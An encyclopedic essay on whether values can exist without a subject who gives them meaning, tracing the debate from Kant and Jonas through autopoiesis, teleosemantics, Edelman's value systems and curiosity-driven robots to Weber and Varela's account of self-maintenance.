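# Can values be specified without presupposing a subject who gives them meaning? The problem of a priori semantics

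## The question, and how it stood from Kant to 1980

The problem of a priori semantics, in the philosophy of biology and cognitive science, concerns the origin of value, in the sense of something's being good or bad for a system. Water, for example, is good for a plant, and frost is bad for it. But value of this kind seems to need a subject who gives things meaning, and it is not obvious what in a plant, a bacterium or a machine could be that subject. One common answer is that evolution or a programmer built the values into the mechanism. Critics from the enactive approach, which takes cognition to be the activity by which a self-maintaining system brings about a world that matters to it, reply that this answer relies on an a priori semantics, that is, meaning that a mechanism has before, and independently of, any activity that uses it. The critics must then explain where values come from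 without simply assuming a subject at the start.

### A robot and a lamp

A small wheeled robot has a light sensor on each side. Each sensor feeds the motor on the opposite side, so when a lamp stands to the left, the right wheel turns faster and the robot turns towards the lamp. The builder wants the robot to end up under the lamp, and by that standard it does well. But is the light good for the robot? If the builder swaps the two wires, the robot drives into a dark corner as smoothly as it drove to the lamp. The builder will call that a fault, but nothing in the robot makes it one. The builder could add a memory register named "reward", whose number goes up in bright light, and have the robot adjust its steering to raise the number. But a programmer chose that name, and the circuit would run the same way if the register were named "penalty". Adding a solar panel and a battery makes the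 case harder, because the robot now stops moving if it stays too long in the dark. Yet the stopped robot is still in good order, so we still have to ask whether stopping is bad for it or only for somebody who hoped to see it move.

A norm is a standard by which a state or an act can go well or badly, rather than merely happen. Most people think a heart that stops pumping has gone wrong, but a stone rolling downhill does so neither rightly nor wrongly. Content is how a state represents the world as being, so that the state can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. If the robot drives to a lamp's reflection in a mirror, it has made a mistake only if the voltage from its sensors stood for a lamp. If the voltage stood for brightness, or for nothing at all, the robot made no mistake. Anything with content is subject to at least one norm, that of accuracy. It would take further argument to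 show that anything subject to a norm has content, since a wilting plant is doing badly but is not wrong about anything.

Such a norm could come from a designer, as it does from the builder here. That works well enough for machines, but a designer is already a subject with purposes, so anyone who wants to explain how purposes arise at all must also explain the designer. The norm could instead come from an evolutionary history. Bacteria that swam towards sugar left more descendants than those that did not, and on this view that history makes swimming towards sugar the right thing for the descendants to do, although nobody intended it.

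The norm may also come from an observer who finds it convenient to describe what the system does as success or failure. The cybernetician Stafford Beer gave an example in his preface to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980). If we describe a car as a system for getting from A to B, the water in its radiator is an input and the distance it covers is an output. But if two men push the car up to another one, connect the two batteries with leads, start the engine and run it hard in neutral, the movement becomes an input and the warming of the water an output. An onlooker who knew nothing about cars could not tell from the measurements which description was correct.

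The remaining candidate is the system itself, if it has something to lose. This is perhaps the natural answer for an animal, but it is also the most likely to be circular. Some would rather reject the question. Villalobos and Ward point out in *Living systems* that the language of purpose and valuation is usually out of place in scientific descriptions of nature, and they ask whether living beings differ so radically from everything else that biologists should use it to describe them.

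### Two kinds of circle

An explanation is circular when it defines value by meaning and meaning by value. If someone says that sugar is good for a bacterium because of what it means to the bacterium, and that it means something to the bacterium because it is good for it, he has explained neither value nor meaning. Immanuel Kant described a similar circle in the *Critique of Judgement*. A scientist brings God into natural science to explain the purposiveness of nature, then uses this purposiveness to prove that God exists. Kant called that a "delusive circle" and thought it left both natural science and theology uncertain.

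A process in the world can be circular without any such fault. A cell's metabolism builds the membrane around the cell, and the membrane keeps the molecules of the metabolism close enough together to keep reacting and building membrane. If the loop is broken at any point, the whole process eventually stops. Every step is ordinary chemistry, and a chemist can describe the whole loop without using the word "good".

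Writers on this subject often deal with circular processes and circular definitions at once, and it takes some care to tell them apart. Barrett, a philosopher at the University of Navarra, sums up the enactive view of mind as a "circular process of value-guided value generation". This phrase describes a process if the enactive theorist can specify the steps in terms other than value, such as chemistry or an animal's movements. But if the guiding value can be defined only through the value it generates, the phrase does not yet describe anything.

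Every account of value therefore faces three tests. The first is whether anyone can identify the system without already speaking of value or meaning. The second is whether the standard of good and bad is the system's own or belongs to a designer or an onlooker. The third is whether anything means something to the system beyond helping or harming it. The robot easily passes the test of identification, since it can be described as a chassis with two wheels and some wire, but it fails the test of ownership. The sucrose example in *Life and mind*, by the philosopher Evan Thompson (2004), bears on the third test. Thompson observes that nothing in the structure of the sucrose molecule makes it food, and that it is food only in relation to the metabolism of something like a bacterium. That may be enough to make sucrose good for the bacterium, but it does not show that the bacterium represents sucrose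 as sweet, as lying in a certain direction, or as anything else that could turn out to be false.

### Kant's natural purpose

The second part of Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790) deals with the appeal to ends, purposes or goals in natural science, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* describes it. Kant first sets aside mere usefulness. When the sea drew back from the northern plains, it left behind sand, the soil in which pines grow best. Kant holds that we may say nature laid down the sand for the pines only if the pines are themselves a purpose of nature. Similarly, grass is necessary for the ox and the ox for human beings, but Kant remarks that we do not see why human beings must exist. Each thing in such a chain has a purpose only through the next. The same is true of the robot's light, which serves the robot's arrival under the lamp, which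 in turn serves the builder, who is outside the robot.

Kant used the term "natural purpose" for something that is both a purpose in itself and a product of nature. He provisionally described it as a thing that is "both cause and effect of itself". His example is a tree. A tree produces other trees of its kind, and so preserves the kind. It also produces itself as an individual, because it grows by turning the matter it takes in into material that nothing outside it could have supplied. Its parts also maintain one another. The tree produces its leaves, but the leaves also sustain the tree, which will die if it loses them repeatedly.

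Kant knew that the formula was puzzling. Causes ordinarily come before their effects. With purposes, an effect also seems to bring about its cause, but it does so through an idea. The rent from a house is an effect of the house, while the thought of that rent led somebody to build it. Purposes therefore seem to require a mind, but a natural purpose cannot depend on a mind outside it, or it would be an artefact. So Kant sets two conditions for a natural purpose. Its parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, and they must produce one another, each being both cause and effect of the others' form. A watch meets the first condition but not the second, because one wheel moves another without making it, and a watch does not replace its missing parts or repair itself. Kant calls something that meets both conditions an "organised and self-organising being". Weber and Varela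 (2002) argue in *Life after Kant* that this is where the term self-organisation, in its modern sense, entered biology.

In section 75 of the *Critique*, Kant restricts his claim to human judgment. He holds that human beings, given the minds they have, can judge how certain things are possible only by conceiving of a cause with intentions. He does not claim that only such a cause could have produced them, which would be a claim about the things themselves and would need proof. In his vocabulary, the concept of a natural purpose is regulative, meaning that it guides enquiry, and not constitutive, as it would have to be to tell us what the object is.

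His reason is that he thinks human understanding moves from parts to wholes. We can grasp a whole as the result of its parts acting on each other, but we can grasp how a whole could determine its parts only if an idea of the whole came first and guided their making. Kant calls a thing a purpose when the idea of it is its cause. Organisms therefore look purposive to us because of a limit in our understanding. A mind that grasped wholes directly might find the ground of the same organism in mechanism, and Kant nowhere denies that such a ground exists.

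Kant thought this "as if" was indispensable. He held that people who dissect plants and animals can no more give up the assumption that nothing in these organisms is in vain than physicists can give up the principle that nothing happens by chance. He also told those who study organisms to push mechanical explanation as far as it would go, but predicted that no human being would ever understand the production of a blade of grass from mechanical causes alone. Many later biologists kept the "as if" but no longer considered it necessary. According to Weber and Varela, they used the term teleonomy and came to treat purpose as a manner of speaking that a causal description can always replace.

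Kant's natural purpose only partly meets the demand for identification. The claim that the parts of a tree produce and sustain one another is causal, and a gardener can check it by stripping the leaves. The claim that the parts are possible only through the whole can't be checked this way, because in Kant's account the idea of the whole is a ground of knowledge for whoever is judging the tree. He leaves little doubt about ownership. The purposes lie in the idea of the person who judges, so the norm comes from an observer, though one who has no choice about supplying it.

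In *Empirical Access to Life's Teleological Forces*, Christoph Hueck reads Kant as asking how we know that an organism is purposive, not whether it is. He concludes that anyone who claims to see purposiveness as a feature of the organism itself has already brought in "concepts of reason". That is true, but needing a concept to recognise something leaves open whether what we recognise belongs to us or to the object. Kant argued that we also need a concept to experience one event as the cause of another, and he did not infer that causes are a mere manner of speaking. Hueck himself holds that the purposiveness we add in thought corresponds to something in the organism.

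### Jonas's reversal

The philosopher Hans Jonas, who developed his view of the organism from the early 1950s on, disagreed with Kant's starting point. Kant's critical philosophy starts with a mind that observes an organism and works out how it must judge what it sees. Jonas objected that this mind belongs to a living body and knows purpose from its own wanting and striving before it judges anything. He held that this is true even of causality, which we first experience in the effort of pushing against something that resists. He concluded that "life can only be known by life", in the translation of Weber and Varela, who later based their own theory of natural purposes on both Kant and Jonas. They count him among several mostly German writers who put the living individual back at the centre of biology, including Jakob von Uexküll, with his idea of an animal's own lived world.

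Thompson explains the slogan as a claim about the conditions of knowledge. The mathematician Laplace imagined an intellect that knows the exact state of every particle. On Jonas's view, such an intellect would not find organisms among the particles if it had no body, because it would lack the concept of an organism, which comes only from having a living body of one's own.

Jonas also argued from metabolism, relying much less on introspection. A stone remains the same stone by keeping its matter, whereas an organism keeps its identity by continually exchanging matter. An organism whose matter is no longer being exchanged has died. Organisms therefore exist because of what they do, and Jonas called their existence "their own achievement". Thompson reports that Jonas named this condition "needful freedom". An organism is free of any particular portion of matter and, for the same reason, must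 keep finding more. It is precarious because its processes stop unless it keeps them going. Jonas saw this need as a first form of concern, and he held that even the simplest living things have an interest in their own continuation. The robot needs current to move, but it remains a robot without it.

The argument from metabolism makes it plausible that the standard of good and bad lies within the system itself. If a thing exists only through its own activity, then whatever helps or hinders that activity affects whether the thing exists at all, and nobody outside has to stipulate that this matters. Still, saying that a thing will cease unless it acts is different from saying that it has an interest in not ceasing. A candle flame also keeps its shape while matter passes through it, and goes out when the wax is gone, but few people would credit it with an interest.

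Jonas closes the gap by appealing to our own case. We know such an interest from within, we belong to the same evolutionary continuum as every other living thing, and he asks where inwardness could begin if not at the beginning of life. This argument is the weaker one, because a trait can appear late in a lineage without having existed faintly from the start, as flight did among the ancestors of birds, even if no sharp line marks where it began. Thompson, who mostly agrees with Jonas, does not attribute consciousness to cells. He sees no reason to think that a single cell has any access to its own evaluations, and he thinks a felt self probably requires a nervous system.

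Identification also poses a problem, because "concern" and "interest" are already value terms. If concern is what distinguishes an organism from a flame, then explaining concern by appeal to the organism is circular. The description of metabolism avoids this objection because it can be given without those terms. Neither argument accounts for representational content, since a creature might need sugar and have a real stake in getting it without representing anything.

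### Autopoiesis without purpose

In an essay dated 1973, which forms the second half of *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela set out to describe living things without using value terms. They wanted to know what all living systems have in common. They thought evolutionary theory had drawn attention away from this question by shifting the focus from the individual to the species. Many of their colleagues declined to say what a living system is. Maturana and Varela's approach was mechanistic, admitting no force or principle that is not found in the physical universe. They even called living systems machines, meaning units whose workings result from the relations among their components, whatever the components are made of. They called these relations the machine's organisation.

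Some machines hold one of their own variables steady, as a warm-blooded body does with its temperature. An autopoietic machine holds its own organisation steady. This organisation is a network of processes that produce components, which interact to continually regenerate the network and set its boundary, making it a distinct thing in space. In a cell, reactions produce the enzymes that run the reactions and the membrane that encloses them. None of the processes in a car makes its pistons, which come from a factory. A crystal's organisation depends on the positions of its components, which can stay as they are, but an autopoietic organisation consists only of production, so the machine no longer exists once production stops.

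Maturana and Varela's remarks on feedback apply to the robot with the lamp. They say that someone who describes a machine whose output comes back to it through the environment is really describing a larger machine that includes the environment. When the robot moves, the light on its sensors changes, and that change alters how it moves. By their reckoning, the loop belongs to the robot, room and lamp together, and the experimenter drew the boundary around the robot, whereas a cell draws its own.

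Maturana and Varela concluded, in words Thompson quotes, that living systems are "purposeless systems". Their chapter *Dispensability of Teleonomy* sets out to show that the notions of teleology and teleonomy are unnecessary for understanding the living organisation. They granted that people make machines with some aim in view, but held that the aim belongs to the people and is not a property of the machine. We mention it because it helps a listener to picture the machine. Their general principle is that an observer sees both the system and its surroundings, and describes how they fit together. Whatever appears only in this double view is part of the description and no part of how the system works. For example, a biologist who says that a bacterium swims in order to feed has the sugar, the bacterium and the later meal all in view. Beer welcomed the conclusion in his preface to *Autopoiesis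 and Cognition*, having long believed that purpose is a "mental construct imported by the observer".

So Maturana and Varela, like Kant, leave purpose with the observer. But Kant thought that no human being could make sense of an organism without purpose, whereas they offered a specification of the organism that does without it. This was a real advance on the test of identification. Thompson is right that their conditions for a self-producing organisation contain no reference to an end, purpose, goal or function. Their account describes a circular process without being a circular explanation. They do speak of a system's "compensation" of disturbances, which may sound like the restoring of a proper state, but a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl compensates in the same sense. A more serious reservation is that their specification may still depend on an observer. Beer insists that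 a system is something an observer recognises, not something he finds presented to him. Maturana and Varela can reply that an observer who picks out a cell follows a boundary, the membrane, that the cell has made.

Their denial of purpose is less secure than their definition. They showed that an autopoietic system can be defined without mentioning purpose, but it does not follow that such a system has none. A triangle can be defined by its three sides without mentioning its angles, and it still has angles. To conclude that autopoietic systems have no purpose, they needed the further premise that whatever shows up only when we consider a system together with its surroundings belongs to our description alone. Applied strictly, that premise would imply that sucrose nourishes a bacterium only in our description, since sucrose is a nutrient only in relation to the bacterium's metabolism. Yet sucrose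 nourishes bacteria that no one has ever described.

They were as strict about content as about purpose. In an earlier essay in the same volume, Maturana classes "symbolization" and "information" among the magic words that hide how living systems work, and denies that language transmits information. He did call living a process of cognition, but as Thompson explains, he meant effective conduct, not the representation of an independent world. Conduct can only be effective by some standard, and Maturana supplies one in a postscript on ethics. He writes there that values arise among people because people can observe themselves and comment on what they do, and that no system of values is absolute. Yet he also holds that a human being's only final reference for valid behaviour lies in interactions that directly or indirectly maintain his living organisation. This is a norm based on self-maintenance,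 but Maturana allows it only within the domain of descriptions, so it applies only to a creature that can describe itself. By his rule, a bacterium has no norm of its own, because it maintains its organisation but describes nothing.

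## Values built in by evolution or by a designer, from 1984

According to the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, a bacterium has norms whether or not anybody describes it. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she traced both norms and content to natural selection. Her theory is the best-known version of teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content from the functions natural selection has given to a mechanism. Anyone who says that evolution built values into an animal needs to explain how it could do so, and hers is the most careful explanation available.

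### From selected effects to content

A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping noise and adds a little to the weight of the body. Only the pumping helps explain why there are hearts today, because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, and the offspring inherited the same kind of heart. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected effect, which Millikan calls its proper function. Roughly, the proper function of a thing is whatever its ancestors did that explains why there are still things of its kind.

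A proper function depends on history, not present performance, so something can malfunction and still have its function. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that were reproduced because they pumped. A function also doesn't have to be performed in most cases. The function of sperm cells is to fertilise eggs, though nearly all of them die without doing so.

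To explain content, Millikan considers pairs of mechanisms that evolved together, one producing a signal that the other uses. The second can do its job the way its ancestors did only if the world is in a certain condition when the signal arrives, and the signal represents that condition. The standard example is the frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described fibres in the frog's optic nerve that respond best to a small dark object moving across the field of view. Signals of this kind trigger the snap of the tongue. Snapping spread among frogs because it fed them, which it could do only when there was food where the tongue landed. So the signal means, roughly, that there is food in that place. A frog will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it, and the signal is then false.

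Nobody has to give this signal its meaning. Frogs varied, and those that caught more food left more young. Selection has no purposes, and the frog need not understand anything about its optic nerve. Maturana and his three co-authors had titled their paper *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, but he later gave up this way of speaking, along with talk of information in general. He could object that only an observer connects a living frog with its dead ancestors, but the ancestors' meals helped cause the reflex that frogs have now, and would have done so even if no biologist had ever lived.

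Teleosemantics passes the test of identification and, unlike metabolism and autopoiesis, accounts for content, but it has more trouble with ownership. A Pacific salmon stops feeding, swims up a river, spawns and dies, and its organs do what selection shaped them to do the whole time. Nothing has gone wrong by the standard of proper functions, but we might still think that things have gone badly for the fish. This is no objection to Millikan, who set out to explain meaning and not welfare, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to infer what is good for an animal from what its mechanisms are for.

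### Fly, food or small dark thing

Jerry Fodor, in *A Theory of Content* (1990), argued that natural selection can't settle what the frog's signal represents. Where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were flies, and flies were food, so a frog would have left just as many young whether we say its signal represents flies, food or small dark things. But the choice determines whether the frog is mistaken about the pellet, which is a small dark thing but neither a fly nor food.

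Millikan answers that the three descriptions do not explain the frog's success equally well. What frogs ate helped them because it was nourishing. Its darkness did not help, and a nourishing beetle would have done as well as a fly, so the content is food. In 1992 Paul Pietroski tested this answer with imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a liking for red light, so they climb a hill every morning towards the sunrise and escape the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The liking spreads because it protects them. On Millikan's account, the state that draws a kimu uphill should mean something like "no snorfs this way", although no kimu would recognise a snorf if it met one.

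Karen Neander, most fully in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), looks instead at the mechanism that produces the signal. Selection shaped the frog's visual system to respond to size, darkness and motion, but the system cannot respond to nutritional value. On this view, the signal represents a small dark moving thing. This fits how neuroscientists explain such cells, and it avoids attributing beliefs about snorfs to the kimu. The drawback is that a frog that fills its stomach with lead pellets has not misperceived them.

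Each reply gives the signal a definite but different content, and further facts about the frog's environment would probably not decide between them. The dispute is less of a problem for an account of value, because on either reading the pellet fails to feed the frog, and feeding the frog is what snapping is for. So a standard of success may be definite even when the content of the signal is unsettled.

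### The duplicate with no history

The other standard difficulty comes from a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a molecule-for-molecule replica of him. The replica walks home, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. But it has no ancestors, and selection did not produce its heart or brain. If teleosemantics is right, its heart has no function and it has no thoughts.

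Many philosophers take this to refute the theory. Millikan saw the consequence in 1984 and accepted it. David Papineau has since defended her conclusion by comparing teleosemantics with the discovery that water is H2O. He holds that the theory concerns what content actually is, just as the discovery concerns what water actually is. A liquid that merely looked like water would not refute the chemists, even if people naturally took it for water.

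More recent defenders have shortened the history that a function requires. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, calls it a common misunderstanding that only natural selection over evolutionary time can give things functions. The parts of the brain that underlie reading are new in evolutionary terms, yet they have functions. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), holds that functions can come from natural selection, from learning by feedback, and from what a behaviour contributes to the individual's survival. A duplicate would then start with no contents and acquire them as it learned and kept itself alive.

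Papineau's comparison defends the claim about thoughts well, but it works less well for value. Suppose the lightning had made a frog. Without food, it would starve like any other frog, and starving seems bad for it even though it had no parents. Shea's version fits this judgement better, but only because it uses the frog's present survival to explain what ancestry was meant to explain.

### Edelman's value systems

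The biologist Gerald Edelman, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work on antibodies, had already built a theory around selection within the lifetime of a single brain. He first published this theory of neuronal group selection in 1978. In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) starts from the fact that nervous systems vary between individuals far more than an engineer could tolerate in a machine. A newborn animal also doesn't find the world already divided into labelled objects. Edelman therefore rejected the view of the brain as a computer that follows instructions. Development produces a large and varied stock of neuronal groups, each made up of hundreds to thousands of strongly connected neurons. Experience then strengthens the connections of some groups and weakens those of others.

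Such a process needs something to determine which variants it keeps. In evolution, survival and reproduction do this. In Edelman's account of the brain, a value system does it. This is a separate part that steers learning by signaling how well things are going.

Reaching for an object shows how a value system works. The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein had pointed out that an arm has more freedom in its joints than it needs to bring the hand to a given point, so something has to narrow down the countless combinations of movements that would work. In the proposal that Olaf Sporns and Edelman published in 1993, the arm at first moves at random. Whenever the hand happens to come near the target, the value system becomes active and strengthens the connections that took part in the movement. Over many trials, the random movements turn into reaching. Nobody has to specify the movement itself, so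 the same value system will suit a long arm or a short one. In a passage that Rohde and Di Paolo quote in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, Sporns and Edelman describe value systems as "already specified during embryogenesis as the result of evolutionary selection upon the phenotype".

Edelman and his colleagues built this into a computer simulation, Darwin III, which had one movable eye and a four-jointed arm with a sense of touch at the end. Edelman phrases one of its values as "seeing is better than not seeing". In the simulation this amounts to a rule that strengthens recently active synapses when light strongly stimulates the centre of the retina. With enough experience of moving objects, the eye came to follow them, though no program specified how. The simulation also learned to respond differently to different objects. Given eight trials with each of 55 objects, it separated those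 that were both striped and bumpy from the rest. When the researchers removed the value networks, its behaviour did not settle into any pattern.

They got a similar result with a physical robot called NOMAD, a wheeled device about a metre high with a camera and a magnetic snout. It learned to collect coloured blocks and sort them by how much light they reflected, using value signals that came through the snout. It stopped doing so when the researchers cut or disturbed the value circuits.

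This is impressive because the builders put in so little. A rule about light on the retina contains nothing about pursuit, and the system formed categories that no rule specified. Edelman also stresses that the signal comes from inside the system and doesn't depend on an outside observer to measure its errors. But cutting the circuits only tests whether the system needs them to learn, not whether seeing is good for Darwin III.

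"Values are arbitrary", Edelman writes. He means that any given version of Darwin III has specific values, which stand in for characteristics that evolution could have fixed in an animal. Darwin III was designed to embody evolutionary and developmental steps that "might have yielded such a phenotype". On Millikan's theory, a merely possible evolutionary history doesn't give its value networks functions. Darwin III has no ancestors that left more descendants because they saw more, so whatever functions the networks have come from the intentions of the people who built them. If they had reversed the rule, the eye would presumably have learned to avoid the light, much as the lamp-seeking robot does when its wires are swapped.

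Rohde and Di Paolo, who criticize the idea, acknowledge that in animal brains, groups of cells in the brain stem and limbic system respond to salient events and modulate synaptic changes in the cortex. These cells have an evolutionary history, so a follower of Millikan can say what they are for. The borrowing is a mistake only when someone describes a programmed circuit as though it had that history too.

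Robot builders took up the idea quickly. *Multilevel analysis of classical conditioning in a behaving real world artifact* (Verschure, Wray and colleagues, including Sporns and Edelman, 1995) applied the approach to classical conditioning, the kind of learning by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal for food. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier then recommended value systems for autonomous robots in general in their textbook *Understanding Intelligence* (1999). As Rohde and Di Paolo quote them, they held that an autonomous agent must be able to judge "what is good for it and what is not", and that its value system lets it do so.

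### Rutkowska's ghost

Julie Rutkowska, a developmental psychologist at the University of Sussex, approached these robots with a question from Jean Piaget. How can development lead so reliably to certain outcomes, such as reaching and walking, if nothing specifies those outcomes at the start? In *Computation, Dynamics and Sensory-Motor Development* (1996), Rutkowska concluded that Darwin III was much less of an answer than it seemed, and she argued the point further in *What's Value Worth?* (1997).

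Rutkowska notes that before training, the object near the arm is something to reach for only from an observer's point of view. The value scheme builds the observer's description of the task into the mechanism by treating the hand's being near the object as good. She asks whether this is a "vestigial ghost in the machine", borrowing Gilbert Ryle's phrase for the Cartesian mind that sits inside the body and directs it. The ghost is vestigial because it plans no movements, but it does provide what she calls a "stop rule", which fixes in advance what counts as success. Without this rule, Darwin III never learns to reach. She finds it much like the error signal that an experimenter supplies to a neural network, or the fitness function that a programmer uses to select among artificial creatures.

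Edelman would reply that evolution supplied the value scheme. Rutkowska calls this passing the buck, since we then need to know how such a scheme could evolve. This is too strong as an objection to all built-in values. Selection is a real process, and where biologists can show that it favoured a certain circuit, it explains where the value came from. In the robots, however, the explanation stops at the programmer. Even for animals, the appeal to evolution creates a problem for Edelman, who wanted to put individual experience at the centre, because the more of the outcome evolution has settled, the less there is for individual experience to explain.

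Newly hatched chicks peck all around a grain and seldom touch it, but within a couple of weeks their pecks converge on it. The records look rather like those of Darwin III's arm. In 1956 the ethologist Eckhard Hess reported that when chicks wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side, their pecks also converged, but on a spot beside the grain. Rutkowska suggests that practice was refining a link between eye and beak that the chicks already had. If success in touching the grain had been building that link from nothing, we would expect the pecks to have shifted to the grain's actual position. So movements that converge on a target are poor evidence that experience established the aim.

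Rutkowska's most practical complaint is about what she calls restrictive semantics. In 1995 Scheier and Pfeifer described a robot that learned to distinguish objects it could grasp, objects it could push and objects it should ignore. Grasping and pushing each had its own value scheme. The robot could physically slap or shake things, and random variation might well have made it do so, but no value scheme would have reinforced the movement, so it would have disappeared. Infants slap and shake whatever they are given. Rutkowska finds it incredible that they have a separate value scheme for every such habit, and in the 1997 paper, as quoted by Rohde and Di Paolo, she calls for "some more general purpose style of value".

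Pfeifer and Scheier concede much of this. Rohde and Di Paolo report Pfeifer and Scheier's view that a value system must trade specificity against generality. Very specific values make the robot's behaviour inflexible, while very general ones don't constrain it enough for the robot to learn anything in particular. For example, "hand near block" is good guidance for an arm but useless for anything else, and "do whatever works" applies to every case but helps only if the robot can already tell what works.

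One way to loosen the restriction is to let the value system learn. *Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior* (Sporns and colleagues, 2001) describes a later simulation, Darwin V, whose value system could modify its own responses in conditioning tasks. Such a system can come to respond to events its builders never listed, but its initial responses and the rule for changing them are still part of the design. Learning therefore partly answers Rutkowska's complaint about flexibility, but not her question about where the values come from.

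### Novelty and learning progress

A more radical response is to define values without reference to any object or movement. Instead of rewarding a robot for grasping, one can reward it for finding something new, or for getting better at predicting what will happen. Oudeyer and Kaplan define this idea precisely in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* They borrow the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's term "collative variables" for properties such as novelty, surprise and complexity, which depend on comparing one piece of information with another. On their definition, a motivation is intrinsic if it depends mainly on such comparisons and not on what the stimuli mean. The robot has a number of channels whose values change over time, and a measure of intrinsic motivation cannot presuppose whether a channel carries temperature, colour or the charge of a battery. This looks like the general-purpose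 value that Rutkowska wanted, and it would avoid restrictive semantics by doing without semantics altogether.

Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *Motivational principles for visual know-how development*, tried out such values on AIBO, Sony's robot dog. They reduced its vision to the position of the brightest point in each image and let it move only its head. A prediction device guessed the next sensory state from the present state and movement. If e(t) is the error of that guess, the predictability is

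P(t) = 1 − e(t),

and the reward for predictability is

r(t) = P(t) − P(t−1) if this is positive, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets its reward for an increase in predictability. If the reward were for a high level of predictability, the robot could earn it by staring at a wall. A robot rewarded for large prediction errors would watch pure noise forever, although it can learn nothing from noise.

In a simulation with a moving light, the robot with this reward explored the range of its head movements and soon predicted their effects well. A reward for increasing familiarity also produced exploration. When Kaplan and Oudeyer instead rewarded a stable head position, the robot stopped moving its head. When they rewarded a stable position of the light within its view, it learned to follow the light without any rule about following. The robot's body and the room were the same each time, and its behavior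 depended on which variable they had chosen to reward. They also set how much each reward counts when a robot has several.

The formula for predictability also contains a choice, since it rewards a rise and subtracts nothing for a fall. A robot whose predictability alternated between 0.8 and 0.9 would earn 0.1 on every second step without ever knowing more. Kaplan and Oudeyer did observe small oscillations near the maximum, which they interpret as the exploration of new movements, and they may well be right. But the formula does not supply the idea of progress we need to tell exploration from wavering. The choice of channels has a similar effect. Oudeyer and Kaplan allow the measure to be restricted to some of the robot's channels, and if the designer leaves out the microphone, no sound will ever count as novel.

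In *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, Merrick (2010) compared several such values on one Lego robot shaped roughly like a crab. Two motors drove its left and right legs, and sensors measured the motors' positions and the body's tilt and acceleration. One version received rewards for novelty, a second for "interest", which is highest at moderate novelty, and a third for competence, which Merrick defined through the robot's learning error. A fourth received random rewards for comparison. Each version ran five times for 4,000 steps, or about half an hour.

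She measured how much of its time the robot spent in repeated cycles of postures, how many different cycles it learned, how long they were, and how many distinct situations its network had registered. She did not measure whether the robot achieved anything useful. The robots with any of the three motivations behaved significantly more stably than the random one, though they still spent more than half of their time outside learned cycles. The three did not differ significantly from one another in stability. With novelty or interest, the robot tended to repeat a cycle briefly and return to it later, while with competence it repeated a cycle for longer and then usually never returned to it.

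Most of the cycles consisted of two or three postures, such as raising and lowering the legs. A few were much longer, up to 106 postures, but had no clear function. None of the robots learned to walk, which Merrick found disappointing. In earlier work, a simpler robot with a single motor had walked after the competence reward was changed to also punish keeping still. With one version of the interest reward, the crab never moved from its starting posture, because that posture always kept a tiny positive interest while untried postures began at zero. It also scored very high for stability. Merrick's remedy was to add an aversion to very low novelty.

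Her disappointment is reasonable, but it comes from her own standard. The novelty reward does not rank walking above lifting a leg, so by that measure the crab that went nowhere was not failing. A general value frees the robot from a list of approved actions, but it also removes any ground for saying that the robot should have walked. If the designer supplies one, for example by punishing stillness, the value becomes specific again. This is the trade-off that Pfeifer and Scheier described, here in a machine with two motors.

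Later work showed that such rewards can do more than the modest results of 2010 suggested. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained programs on 54 simulated environments, many of them video games, with prediction error as the only reward. The programs often made good progress in the games even though they never received the score. Noise remained a problem. When the researchers put a television in a maze and let the program change the channel at random, the program learned the maze more slowly.

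Burda and colleagues observed something that bears directly on whether this kind of reward can make anything good or bad for the system that has it. They gave no penalty for dying in a game, but the programs learned to avoid it. Dying sent them back to the beginning, which they had seen so often that they made almost no prediction errors there and so got almost no reward. If dying had led somewhere unfamiliar, the same reward would have taught them to seek it out.

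## Value derived from self-maintenance, 2002 to 2005

A bacterium that runs out of food cannot start over the way a program can after losing a life in a video game. In 2002, Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela traced value to this difference. Varela had developed the theory of autopoiesis with Maturana almost thirty years earlier. Weber and Varela separate two things that biologists have called teleology. One is the apparent design of living things, which Darwin explained by natural selection. The other is the purposiveness of a single organism striving to keep itself going, which had been Kant's main concern. They thought that modern biologists had explained the design and then wrongly dismissed the striving as an illusion.

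### From self-production to a point of view

Weber and Varela do not number the steps of their argument, but it comes to this:

1. A cell continuously produces its own components, among them the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It thereby makes itself a distinct individual.
2. Its existence is precarious. The components decay, and the cell can replace them only with matter and energy from outside, so it will cease to exist if its activity stops.
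3. Whatever the cell encounters may therefore prolong its activity or cut it short. Sugar prolongs it, and a poison cuts it short.
4. So there is a point of view, the cell's own, from which some encounters are good and others bad.

The first three steps come from biology. Step 1 is the theory of autopoiesis, which a biochemist could check by tracing which reactions make the membrane. Jonas had emphasized the precariousness in step 2, but we don't need his philosophy to see that a starved cell falls apart. Step 3 follows from the other two if we read "prolong" and "cut short" as statements about time.

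Step 4, which comes from Jonas, is the only step that uses the words "good" and "bad". Nothing in the first three steps requires a biochemist to use them. Weber and Varela introduce them by calling self-production a "self-affirmation", referring to Jonas's idea that life says "Yes!" to itself and so declares itself a value.

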